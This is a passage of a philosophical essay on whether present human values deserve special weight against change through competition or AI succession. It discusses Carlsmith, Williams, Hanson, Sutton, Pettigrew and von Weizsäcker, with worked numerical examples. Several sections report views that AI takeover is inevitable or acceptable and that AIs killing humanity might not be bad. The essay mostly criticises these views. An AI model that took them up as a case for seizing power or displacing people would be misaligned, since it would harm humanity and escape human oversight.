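One argument for keeping present values is that if competition replaces them, the outcome gives people little reason to think the new values are better. People can judge a future only by values they hold or could come to hold for reasons they recognise. Present values have survived at least some criticism, since people have argued about their values, tried to live by them and given some up. Success in competition shows only that a set of values helps its holders win.

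How little depends on how closely winning is connected with being good. Suppose that one new moral outlook in ten is better than the present one, and that a better outlook defeats a worse one in six contests out of ten. If a new outlook has won, the chance that it is better is

(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4),

or about 14 per cent. If better outlooks won nine contests out of ten, it would be 50 per cent. Somebody who agrees with Millidge that competition tends to produce kindness will choose a figure nearer to nine. The examples of exploitation and cruel customs that repeated games can sustain are a reason to choose a lower one.

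In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. A deep atheist doesn't expect either to produce good things unless somebody who cares about them intervenes. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith said that human civilisation carries a seed of goodness that wouldn't simply appear again elsewhere if people died out. He also doubted that all intelligent minds would reach the same morality by reflection. Moral philosophers mostly start from their intuitions and make them consistent, so a mind whose only intuition was that paperclips are good would have nothing to lead it to kindness.

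But present values also came partly from competition. If winning is poor evidence that values are good, it is poor evidence for present values too. The fact that the people who hold them approve of them adds little, because almost everybody approves of their own values. Carlsmith himself makes a version of this point, noting that people at the end of any long process of moral change can look back and call it progress.

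The best reply is that people may be able to check a belief wherever it came from. A child may learn arithmetic out of fear of a teacher and later find that the sums are right. People can check a moral belief against their other moral beliefs, as when opponents of slavery appealed to the sympathy and fairness that many slave owners already showed one another. This test is weaker than checking a sum, because it can't reveal a mistake that all of a person's values share. Still, it gives people a reason to trust the values that have withstood the most criticism, and to want that criticism to continue.

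The argument about evidence therefore supports preserving the process by which people reach their values more than preserving the values themselves. Carlsmith expects even good futures to look strange. A visitor to one might be unable to tell whether its answer to a famous unsolved problem in mathematics was correct, but its correctness would still matter. Similarly, strange values might result from careful thought or from a process that had gone badly wrong, and the visitor would need to know how people had reached them.

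People evidently care what happens to others whether or not there is a moral truth on which minds converge. Carlsmith illustrates this with a bet, aimed at people who reply that nothing is at stake without such a truth. A fairy who knows whether there is one will pay them 100 dollars if there is, and will burn them, their families and a hundred innocent children alive if there isn't. Hardly anybody would accept this bet.

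### A process people could accept

People can have grounds to object to a good result if somebody forced it on them. If a landlord moves a town's market during the night, the townspeople may object even if they would have voted for the new site. According to the argument from legitimacy, people have a claim not to have their future settled by a process they would reject, and technological development may settle much of that future. Many people would reject unrestrained competition because it gives them influence according to their power. A path that lets them take part in the decisions is therefore better in one respect, even if the outcome is the same.

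Carlsmith told Patel that he hopes for a future in which many people become more powerful together and no single ruler or machine can ruin everything. He wants that future to be good from as many points of view as possible, and thinks the resources of space make this much easier. Many people could have almost everything they want with a tiny share of those resources, so refusing them that share would be hard to justify.

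But no process pleases everybody. Even if only one person in a million rejected it, 8,000 of 8 billion people would object. Future people can't take part, though they may far outnumber people alive today. If people today fix the future according to their own values, they may wrong their descendants in the same way that competition would wrong people today. Carlsmith recalls Thomas Jefferson's remark that a grown man shouldn't be made to wear the coat that fitted him when he was younger.

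The claim has to be weaker than a veto. It could require that people have a real chance to object, that nobody manipulates them, and that later generations can still change course. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because a process that shapes people's minds can also lead them to approve of it. This claim again supports continuity of process, but it also requires some continuity of content because, as Carlsmith points out, democracy and free speech work only if enough citizens are decent and care about the truth.

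Patel raised the more troubling objection that Stalin also believed he was guarding something precious against competition. Stalin's campaign against the better-off peasants contributed to a famine that killed millions. Carlsmith answers that most people accept the use of force to stop an aggressor who is about to kill them, but that force used to steer the distant future towards one's own ideals needs a much stronger justification, which it usually lacks. The argument from legitimacy therefore limits what people may do to preserve their values, including the values that the other arguments give them reason to keep.

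### Whether loyalty to humans is a prejudice

All four arguments begin with what people value. The philosopher Bernard Williams defends this starting point in *The Human Prejudice*, though it may seem no better than nationalism on a larger scale. He denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans are either important or unimportant. Someone can rescue strangers from a burning building because the strangers are human without believing that humans matter most to the universe. Humans matter more to us, and we are the ones asking whether humans are important.

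Williams thinks favoring human beings differs from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they claimed that other races were less intelligent or less moral, and these claims were false and self-serving. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Racists also treated the question of how groups should live together as a question of how one group should treat the other. With animals, Williams argues, the only question there could be is how we should treat them, because they cannot argue back.

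Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who feels all suffering equally. He thinks anyone who felt every creature's pain as vividly as their own, even for a moment, would want to destroy the planet to end it. In his view, people can stay sane only if they care more about some beings than others.

Williams's last example is close to the choice between technological paths. In it, benevolent aliens arrive who run peaceful societies better than humans do. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some other peculiarities. Some humans would want to cooperate on principle and others would resist. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that people already use without needing to name it. If the cooperators accept every improvement that impartial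 principles recommend, they might also have to accept the removal of humanity.

This shows that species loyalty is intelligible, but not how strong it should be. *The Human Prejudice* leaves open which loyalties deserve respect, and Williams admits that lies and violence often accompany loyalty to a group. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, adds that somebody can reject human privilege from a human point of view rather than a cosmic one. For example, a person can feel as much for a chimpanzee as for a child without claiming to be an impartial observer.

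In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how agents with different values should treat one another and share power. He gives species less importance than Williams does. In the interview with Patel, he said that lineage matters because something in human civilisation now pushes the world towards good things, and he doubted that most people equate a good future with one that belongs to their genetic descendants. If another kind of being did this better, his reason for preferring humans would weaken, but Williams's resisters would still have theirs. Carlsmith also thinks that unlimited power would be frightening in a human for many of the same reasons as in a machine.

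Carlsmith nevertheless warns that strangers can deserve kindness without being trustworthy. Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent his summers among grizzly bears in Alaska without bear spray or a fence, and one of them killed and ate him. Bears can matter morally and still be dangerous, and Carlsmith thinks the same may be true of artificial minds. He favours generosity when it requires little sacrifice, partly because he hopes that more powerful beings will treat humans the same way. Someone who holds human values this way has a reason to protect them but no reason to impose them everywhere.

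### Values that are badly mistaken

An English merchant in 1750 could have used all of these arguments to defend a world that included the slave trade. Present values may contain errors just as serious, and preserving all of them would preserve those errors too.

Cohen would answer that justice always overrides the conservative bias, so the bias gave the slave trade no protection. This answer helps only if people can recognise injustice. Bader considers giving existing bad things extra weight against them, just as existing good things get extra weight in their favour, and shows that this could lead people to make things worse. Suppose a situation has a value of −10 and the bias makes it count as −12. A situation worth −11 then looks like an improvement. Once it exists, it counts as −13, so people replace it with one worth −12. After ten such changes, their situation is worth −20, twice as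 bad as when they started.

The merchant could also have pointed out that his business needed successors. Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to want their projects continued only if the projects are worthwhile, and people have to judge that on other grounds. The argument therefore supports continuity of content only for some projects.

The arguments about evidence and legitimacy deal with error better, because both favour preserving the process by which values change. Critics of slavery could use their own society's values against it, and the enslaved had an obvious claim to reject an arrangement that nobody had asked them to accept. If somebody had locked in the merchant's values in 1750, neither kind of correction would have been possible.

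A process that people accept could still lead somewhere that almost everybody alive today would hate. Someone moved mainly by the arguments about evidence and legitimacy would have little reason to object, whereas someone moved by Cohen's or Scheffler's arguments would think a great deal had been lost. A process that people accept can also leave an error uncorrected when the victims can't speak. Animals can't reject how people treat them, and Williams observes that humans will always have to act as their trustees. If later generations kept free debate but lost compassion, they might all agree to keep mistreating animals.

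## The case against giving present values special weight

The merchant of 1750 was as sure of his values as most people today are of theirs. Some writers conclude that people shouldn't judge a future by how closely it resembles the present. Robin Hanson thinks that descendants have always differed from their ancestors and that artificial minds would be another generation of descendants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks people should welcome such successors. Others think a good life counts the same whoever lives it, so preserving present values matters only if it leads to good lives.

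### Descendants who would differ anyway

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues from human history. He assumes that human culture is very flexible, that cultures have changed at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. Even without AI, people might then share the world with descendants as foreign to them as a medieval knight, and much more powerful. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed acceleration. At the present rate, values in twenty years would differ from today's only about as much as today's differ from those of 2006.

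Hanson also argues that AIs would literally be our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. Engineers now give AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and inquiry so that they fit into human society, and AIs that help build later AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on. Natural selection favours helping one's descendants, including strange ones, so Hanson considers hostility to AIs an evolutionary mistake.

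Hanson compares it to keeping everyone on Earth because settlers in space might outnumber the people who stayed, and perhaps kill them. Before anyone leaves, the future settlers are as much our descendants as the future inhabitants of Earth, so he sees no general reason to side with one group against the other. He thinks AIs would also be our descendants, spreading into the space of possible minds.

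His definition of descendants is so broad that it includes conquerors who adopt the religion of the people they conquer. The fact that natural selection favours something is also not a reason to want it, and people who use contraception already reject that reasoning. The comparison with space works only if the settlers are no more dangerous than other descendants. If people on Earth had good evidence that the settlers would come back with weapons, they would have a reason to stop the ships, regardless of whose grandchildren were on board.

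Hanson doesn't expect AIs to be especially dangerous. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he predicts that early AIs will share many human values and habits because companies will build them to fill human roles. He also thinks law and competition, more than goodwill, keep the peace among people and among powerful firms. One reader of an essay by Carlsmith adds that clever people could unite against everyone else but don't, because they don't see themselves as one side, and AIs might not see themselves that way either. Carlsmith thinks this part of Hanson's case needs more argument. Training an AI to do a job needn't give it the values of the people who used to do it, and laws that protect humans may stop working once machines hold most of the hard power.

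Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as claiming that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want later, and that joy is rare among possible minds. He objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, and that people may have a long time to notice and correct what AIs do before losing influence over them.

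Human descendants have an advantage that AIs may lack, because a child born in any century gets hungry, feels pain and usually loves its parents. Modern readers of the *Iliad* reject the slavery in it but understand why Priam begs for the body of his son. AIs that learn from human writing may share some of this, but nobody knows how much. Suppose someone thinks human descendants have a 10 per cent chance of losing everything worth keeping, and AIs have a 40 per cent chance. That person has a reason other than prejudice to fear AIs more. Hanson, who thinks humans are almost as pliable as AIs, would put the two figures closer together.

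### Whether the fear is partiality

After more than a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk, Hanson concluded that the disagreement was best explained by how strongly people side with humans against machines. Those who fear AIs also tend to think that human values change slowly and for good reasons, that AIs would be selfish and able to unite, and that an AI's experiences matter less. He argues that these views would be unlikely to go together unless they came from partiality toward humans.

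One of Hanson's readers suggested another possible explanation, that many critics doubt whether AIs will have values at all. Anyone who thinks of a future AI as a mindless process will give it less moral weight and see no reason why it should care about people. The reader asked Hanson to imagine automated factories building self-driving cars in a world without humans, and to say whether that would be a future with different values or simply a loss.

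A fear can be correct even when it comes from real partiality. A man may dislike his sister's fiancé because of the fiancé's accent and still be right that he is a thief.

In *Partiality*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard distinguished people who favour their group simply because it is theirs from people who think it is objectively better. The second claim can be questioned, but a bare preference is harder to argue with. Hanson said most of the people he had talked to seemed to have a bare preference for humans. He also likes love, laughter and the sacred, but he expects many kinds of mind to have these things, just as they might have language, and he cares less whether the things he likes take a human form. Callard pointed out that this was also just a preference.

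Hanson tried to break the tie with efficiency, which he defines as getting more of whatever people want. Callard doubted that everybody wants more, because some people care about who gets things and would accept a smaller total. Efficiency is also not much help for choosing between futures whose inhabitants want different things, since a world full of paperclips would be very efficient for minds that wanted paperclips and useless to everybody else.

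Hanson does, however, have a separate worry about how values are changing, a process he calls cultural drift. According to Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he thinks the world now has far fewer distinct cultures than it once did, that activism and competition for status make them change quickly, and that selection is too weak to remove the harmful changes. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom, and expects the population to shrink and innovation to stop in roughly 50 to 100 years.

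His proposed remedies include more competent forms of government, such as futarchy, in which betting markets help choose policies. In Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that AI might also help. People who don't want markets to control more of human life seem more willing to let markets control the lives of AIs, and competition might then produce AI cultures that work. This would fail if people protected AIs from markets or forced them to follow human culture.

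One reader asked why anybody would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. Hanson's worry about drift shows that he still rejects changes in values that make a culture less able to survive. But if survival were his only standard, V would be the same as F, and an automated economy with nobody left to enjoy it could score as well as any other admissible path. His fondness for love and laughter suggests that he wants more than survival.

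### Sutton and Faggella on succession

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, thinks that humans will hand over to AI whether they like it or not. Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, interviewed him about this in September 2025, and Sutton gave a four-step argument:

1. No government or shared outlook controls what humanity does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
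3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that AIs or AI-augmented humans will inevitably take over. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but said they were compatible with many different futures, and Sutton agreed that some of these would be bad. The argument therefore concerns who will hold power, not whether we should welcome it. Even if the takeover is inevitable, it still matters which future follows, just as it matters whether a person dies at 30 or at 90, though everyone dies.

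Sutton gives other reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a success in that effort. From the point of view of the universe, he sees designed beings as the latest of four great stages, after stars, planets and life. Parents produce intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, he says, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it deliberately. Present AI fits this description poorly, because engineers train neural networks instead of designing them in detail, and often can't explain what the networks have learned.

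He also thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. Patel answered that kinship wouldn't remove the worry, since the Nazis were human too. Choosing to call an adopted child their own changes how parents treat the child, but it doesn't help them predict what kind of adult the child will become.

Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He added that people who think the world is good are more suspicious of change, and that he thinks the world is pretty bad. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that even a Russian tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind of change was coming. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he finds it presumptuous for one species on one planet to expect to control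 all of it. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February, Sutton (2026) repeats his claim that AI is the universe's inevitable next step. He wants people to embrace it with courage and pride, and he prefers decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear.

But Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That is a present value, and it rules out many successions, including any in which machines seize power. It also fits awkwardly with the claim that succession is inevitable, since consent means little if refusing makes no difference. Sutton could say that each person can still choose their own part in the change, such as whether to augment their mind, even if nobody can prevent the change overall. But that choice gives people limited protection, because other people's choices affect them too. A villager is free not to buy a car, but he may still lose the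 village shop if all his neighbours start driving to the supermarket.

Daniel Faggella is more interested in what the successors should be like. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future. He and the journalist Wright (2026), who writes about evolution and religion, discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient and which kinds of succession people should avoid.

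Faggella asks for a "worthy successor", which requires a standard of worth. A retiring headteacher doesn't need a replacement who shares her hobbies, but she will judge the candidates by what she thinks a school is for. Similarly, someone who asks Faggella's question can give up continuity of lineage and many particular customs, but has to keep the values that define worth. If those values include sentience, they conflict with Land's standard of intelligence, because a highly intelligent machine might feel nothing.

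### What our ancestors would have thought

Many people who distrust present values argue from history. Our ancestors would have disapproved of much that we now value, such as religious freedom and votes for women, and they would have been wrong. We are in the same position towards our descendants, so if their values horrify us, we are probably wrong too. Hanson uses a version of this argument when he asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make later people more like themselves.

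The claim that our ancestors were wrong is the weak step, because we judge them by the values we ended up with. Suppose that values can be placed on a line and that each generation moves one unit left or right at random. After *n* generations, the typical distance from the starting point is √*n*. The hundredth generation will then be about 10 units from the first, 5 from the seventy-fifth and 1 from the ninety-ninth. If people count distance from their own values as error, they will see history as steady improvement, with the worst mistakes furthest back, even though the changes were random and improved nothing. The next generation will see the same pattern, whatever its values are.

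Carlsmith imagines people accidentally creating a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. Those beings would also be glad that nobody had steered the future towards kindness. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after learning what we know and thinking carefully, would be glad they hadn't made us more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would have changed his mind if someone had explained why no person is by nature another's property. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

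Hanson can't easily use this reply, because he thinks reasoning played only a modest part in past changes of values. If so, the Greeks might have remained horrified even after full reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that should make us more relaxed about descendants who would horrify us. The argument supports preserving the process of reflection if reflection drove the changes, but otherwise our approval of the result is no evidence that values improved.

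We can sometimes judge the past without relying only on our own values. Greek parents buried many of their children and grieved for them, so by their own standards modern medicine is a great improvement. Enslaved Greeks could object to slavery without modern philosophy. But we can't settle many other changes this way, such as the decline of honour or of respect for ancestors.

History gives us a reason to be modest about our values. If ten generations were equally confident in ten incompatible views on some question, at most one of them was right, so confidence alone is a poor guide. But the same argument applies to our descendants, so it can lower our trust in our own values without raising our trust in theirs.

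### The reversal test

A preference for present values might also be mere attachment to the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, devised a way to detect this kind of bias, using the enhancement of human intelligence as their main example. It works as follows:

1. Somebody claims that increasing some quantity would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would be good.
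3. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than any nearby amount.
4. Few of the possible amounts have this property, so they owe a reason for thinking that the present one does.
5. If they can't give one, they may simply be biased towards the status quo.

LessWrong's *Reversal Test* applies this to lifespan. People who think longer lives would be bad should either accept that shorter lives would be better or explain why the present length is best. Bostrom and Ord grant that there often is such an explanation, so the test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question.

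Now let the quantity be continuity of content, measured on a scale from 0, where none of today's values survive the next century, to 100, where all of them do. Suppose the present rate of change gives 60. Someone who thinks 50 and 70 would both be worse has to explain what makes 60 the best of the three. If exactly one of the 101 whole numbers on the scale is best, and we know nothing else, the chance that it is 60 is less than 1 per cent.

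Fewer people fail the test than one might expect. Someone who thinks values already change too fast will say that 70 would be better, and so passes. Another person may oppose a path because it would replace compassion with indifference, not because of how much it would change values. Content, process and lineage also need separate tests, since someone may want more change in one and less in another.

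One possible reason for favouring the present amount is that selection has adjusted it. Societies that never changed their values may have failed to cope with new conditions, while those that changed them too fast may have lost the trust that held them together. But selection would favour the amount that was best for competing in the past, which may not be the best for living well in the future. Cohen's conservatism offers a different reason, which is that whatever already exists deserves extra weight. This makes the present amount slightly better than the amounts near it, but it would have done the same for any other starting point.

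A more ordinary reason to give present values special weight is that changing them is disruptive. Suppose that changing a society's values causes a single loss of 100 units, through broken institutions and family quarrels, and then improves life by 2 units a year. The gains make up for the loss after 50 years. People who live through the change may end up worse off, and they can fairly complain. But over thousands of years, a single loss can justify keeping present values only if the improvement is tiny or doesn't last.

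Risk can be a stronger reason to favor present values. If a change is equally likely to gain 10 units or lose 30, its expected result is a loss of 10, and a cautious society should refuse it. But keeping values fixed is risky too, because it may preserve an error that nobody has noticed. Defenders of present values therefore have to show that changing them is riskier. It may be, because a lost value can be hard to recover once nobody wants it back, while people who keep a value can usually abandon it later.

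Bostrom and Ord add a second test to separate such reasons from bias. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so doctors give people a treatment that raises it by the same amount. Later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer unless somebody puts it back. Hardly anyone would put it back, yet those who originally opposed making people cleverer should apparently favour doing so.

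A version for values is less decisive. Suppose that longer lives are about to slow moral change, because old people tend to keep their views, and governments offset this by sending more students abroad. Years later, old people start to retire from public life and the slowing effect ends, so moral change will speed up unless governments cut the exchanges. Many people would leave the exchanges alone, and they should ask why they would have opposed a faster pace before. But some would sincerely want to cut them. Most people think intelligence is good, but they reasonably disagree about how fast morality should change.

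### Good lives, whoever lives them

An impartial welfare view avoids the question of how much continuity is best, because it gives continuity no value of its own. If *w*ᵢ measures how well the life of being *i* goes, the simplest version says that the value of a path is

V = Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over everyone who ever lives on it.

The formula doesn't include a being's species or its similarity to people today. This is appealing in the case of pain. A burn hurts a stranger as much as a friend, and if an artificial mind could feel the same pain, running on silicon wouldn't make that pain matter less. On this view, the merchant's mistake was to leave some people's lives out of the sum.

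Impartial people can still disagree about which path is better. Suppose one path contains 10 billion humans with a welfare of 8 each, and another contains a trillion artificial minds with a welfare of 5 each. The second path has far more total welfare (5 trillion against 80 billion), but the first has a higher average, so someone who thinks averages matter will prefer it.

Supporters also disagree about what makes a life go well. If welfare is pleasure, a paperclip maximiser without feelings has none. If welfare is getting what one wants, the maximiser might have a great deal. If welfare includes friendship and knowledge, as many people believe, then the welfare view counts some present values as good for anybody. A welfare view may also recommend preserving compassion as a means, because minds that care about suffering are more likely to prevent it.

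The hardest consequence to accept is that painlessly killing every human would raise the simple total if it made room for the same number of slightly happier beings. Most people would call this monstrous, as they would if a doctor killed a healthy patient to make room for a more cheerful one. One reader of Carlsmith's essay accepts part of this, saying that an AI's killing all humans would not necessarily be bad from the point of view of the universe, though it would not be "good for free". Williams denied that there is any such point of view.

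In practice, the conflict would probably be rare. Supporting everyone now alive would take a negligible share of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that collected most of it would gain almost nothing by killing them. But this doesn't address the objection that killing them would be wrong even if the gain were large.

On a welfare view, a path can still have no value or negative value. If nobody on it can feel anything, as with Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers, then on most accounts of welfare its V is zero, even if its economic growth and success against rivals give it the highest F of all. If its inhabitants suffer more than they enjoy, V is negative and the path is worse than an empty universe.

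Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so the calculations above are disturbing. The artificial path, with its possible total of 5 trillion, has a higher expected total than the human path if the chance that its minds can feel is above 1.6 per cent. Few people would choose that path on such odds. But if those minds are just as likely to have a welfare of −5, the expected total is zero whatever the chance that they feel. Someone who counts only welfare may not care whether later beings have heard of Shakespeare, but has a very strong reason to find out whether those beings would feel anything, and whether they would mostly feel pain.

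## How to compare paths when values change along the way

People who choose a technological path may also be choosing what later people will value. A couple thinking of emigrating face the same problem if they would come to prefer whichever country they lived in. They can't decide by asking whether they will be glad afterwards, since they would be glad either way.

### Two paths and one weight

Imagine that path A keeps most present values and path B replaces many of them. On present values, A scores 10 and B scores 4. On the values that B would produce, A scores 3 and B scores 12. If present values get a weight of *w* and B's values get the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are

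A: 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 7*w*

B: 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*.

Path A has the higher total only if *w*, the weight on present values, is above 0.6. Someone who weights present and later values equally should choose B, and someone who gives present values twice as much weight should choose A.

This assumes that a point means the same on both scales. It may not, just as a rise of one degree is larger in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. If a point on B's scale is worth *k* points on the present one, A wins only if *w* is above

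3*k*/(2 + 3*k*),

which is 0.43 when *k* is one half and 0.75 when *k* is 2. People who agree about every score and every weight could therefore still choose different paths.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) is about how a person should choose when her values may change. Pettigrew uses a standard method of measuring the strength of her desires by the risks she would take. Suppose she would be equally happy with a cottage by the sea or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome she can think of and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best, the cottage scores 70. But this method doesn't connect her scale to anybody else's, or to the one she will have in twenty years.

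One way to connect the scales is to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best 100. Pettigrew rejects this because a man could then raise his score for a lemon ice cream just by imagining worse and worse tortures. Conversely, if our successors could imagine far better futures than we can, they would seem less satisfied with B even if they loved it.

Pettigrew's solution relies on comparing differences. A woman who has joined the police might judge that she now likes the job more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference, in her old values, between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Two suitable judgements like this fix the scale. But only somebody who remembers both sets of values can make them, and nobody alive in 2400 will remember ours. Each generation overlaps with the next, so people could in principle make the comparison in a chain. If each of ten links added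 a random error of about 10 per cent, the final error would typically be about a third, and the critical weight for A would lie between about 0.5 and 0.7.

### Past, present and future selves

Pettigrew compares a person to a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self is the chief executive, who decides for them all. She should rely on her present beliefs about the facts, because these already reflect what she knows about her beliefs at other times. But she should take a weighted average of her different selves' values.

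His main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now scores police work 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and score police work 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. If we leave out her past selves, and give her present self a weight of *w* and her future self the rest, police work gets 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and conservation gets 5. She should join the police if *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

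Pettigrew's rule counts only how much Aneri's selves on each path value that path, so it ignores the score of only 1 that she would give conservation work as a police officer. He gives the example of a novelist whose literary standards would rise if she wrote her book. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had chosen otherwise. Neither regret matters under the rule, because each comes from comparing her life with one she isn't living.

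This changes the result for paths A and B. If A leaves present values as they are, everyone on it gives it 10, so its total is 10 whatever the weight. B's total is still 12 − 8*w*. A now wins whenever *w* is above 0.25 instead of 0.6, because we no longer count the 3, which came from people who would never exist if we chose A.

The rule seems to reward engineering people to be content. If engineers on path B produced successors who gave B a score of 40 no matter how they lived, A would win only if *w* were above 0.83. Pettigrew discusses a related problem with nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. A nudge can change people's values, and they may then approve of the nudge only because their values changed.

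His theory can partly answer this through the weights. He suggests that a self should get more weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self, if the two share memories and ways of thinking, or if they share values. Engineered strangers who like everything would have few of these connections. If their weight were only 0.1, B's total would be 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6, and A would score much higher. Continuity would then affect both how people judge a path and how much their judgement counts.

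But weights of this kind can also make mistakes harder to correct. The English merchant of 1750 shared few values with the abolitionists who came later, so he could have given their opinion of the slave trade hardly any weight. A civilisation also has no single decision-maker, unlike a person. When Aneri accepts a few dull years for the sake of her later career, she benefits herself, whereas a generation that gives up its way of life for its successors gets nothing back. Pettigrew also assumes, for simplicity, that every possible future contains the same number of selves, but technological paths may differ enormously in how many people live on them.

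The result can also depend on how finely the outcomes are described. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone has to decide whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcomes simply as adopting and not adopting, they score 2 and 1, both now and later, so he should adopt. If he instead separates the futures in which Sophie is an introvert from those in which she is an extrovert, and includes how his tastes would change as he learned more about her, adopting averages 0 with equal weights. He should then not adopt, although nothing about Sophie has changed. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the options finely enough that every self would agree the description includes everything they care about. We can't do this for successors whose concerns we can't predict, so anyone who compares paths should at least try more than one level of detail.

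### Improvement one step at a time

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker thinks it isn't really feasible to directly compare two ways of life when each looks better to people who are used to it. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) asks instead whether people could get from one to the other by a series of improvements. A step is an improvement if the new situation is at least as good as the one just before it, by the tastes people have when they take the step. He assumes people would rather improve in this way than stay where they are, even if they know their tastes will change.

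A person can prefer each change at the time he makes it and still end up where he began. For example, a man moves to the country for the quiet, gets bored, moves back to town for the company and then gets tired of the noise. Von Weizsäcker calls such tastes anti-adaptive. People with adaptive tastes value what they have more than they would if they had something else. They change only when the gain outweighs this attachment, which prevents them from going in circles.

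For example, suppose a family would gain 2 units from replacing all its tea with coffee, not counting the annoyance of the change. Replacing a fraction *s* at once causes 5*s*² units of annoyance, which disappears once the family is used to the new mixture. The family would refuse to replace everything at once, because that brings 2 − 5 = −3. It would accept replacing a fifth, because that brings 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and after five such steps it drinks only coffee. It would not return to tea by the same steps, because each one would bring −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. The family would therefore reject a sudden switch in either direction, but steps of this size are improvements only when they go from tea to coffee.

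Von Weizsäcker proves a general result of this kind. If improvements never go in a circle, and some further conditions hold, there is a single scale R such that

R(*y*) > R(*x*)

exactly when a series of improvements leads from *x* to *y*, starting with people who are used to *x*. In later work, von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, adds that improvements avoid circles if and only if tastes are adaptive. If the result applied to civilisations, it could rank A and B without any weight *w*. But we would have to know the steps between them, and the four scores contain no information about these.

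The result is hard to apply to technology because von Weizsäcker also assumes that, with a given income and given prices, people end up consuming the same things whatever tastes they began with. This rules out cases with more than one stable outcome, such as driving on the left or on the right. If history can lock in different technologies and values, there may be no series of improvements between two paths in either direction, and then R can't rank them.

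Small steps can also lead to an outcome that people would have rejected at the start. Anything people now prefer to their present situation also ranks above it on R, but so may some things they now reject. This is harmless for tastes in coffee, but people could come to accept cruelty in the same way, if each new cruelty was only slightly worse than the last and brought some benefit. Von Weizsäcker's method therefore supports one part of continuity of process, that people accept each step when they take it, but does not test whether they have good reasons for accepting it.

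He extends the method to groups by requiring every member to improve. This test is demanding because a machine that ruined a few hundred weavers would fail it even if it enriched everybody else. The extension also requires people not to mind their neighbours gaining far more than they do. The model covers people who live through the change, but not children who grow up with coffee and have never compared it with tea.

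### What people would want after reflection

Another answer is to use the values people would reach if they knew more and thought better, rather than their present values or those a path happens to produce. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something like this as the aim of a very powerful AI. In a later version, described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would work out what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as quickly as it could, and had better knowledge and control of themselves. It would act on these wishes to the extent that most people would share them. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but they might agree on little else.

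This standard can distinguish changes that have the same effect on people's scores. Reflection would probably raise our own score for B if B's values came from learning that animals suffer more than we think, but probably not if they came from advertising. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds that the idealised people would have "grown up farther together", so reflection needn't be solitary.

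Ideal reflection may not give a single answer, though. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. This view had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he found three problems with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

If a woman's values are right because her idealised self would approve of them, her idealised self can't find out what to value by asking what she herself would approve of, because that would be circular. The woman also has to decide what makes a version of herself ideal, and this already depends on her values. For example, a monk might want his ideal self to be calmer, while a soldier might want his to be braver.

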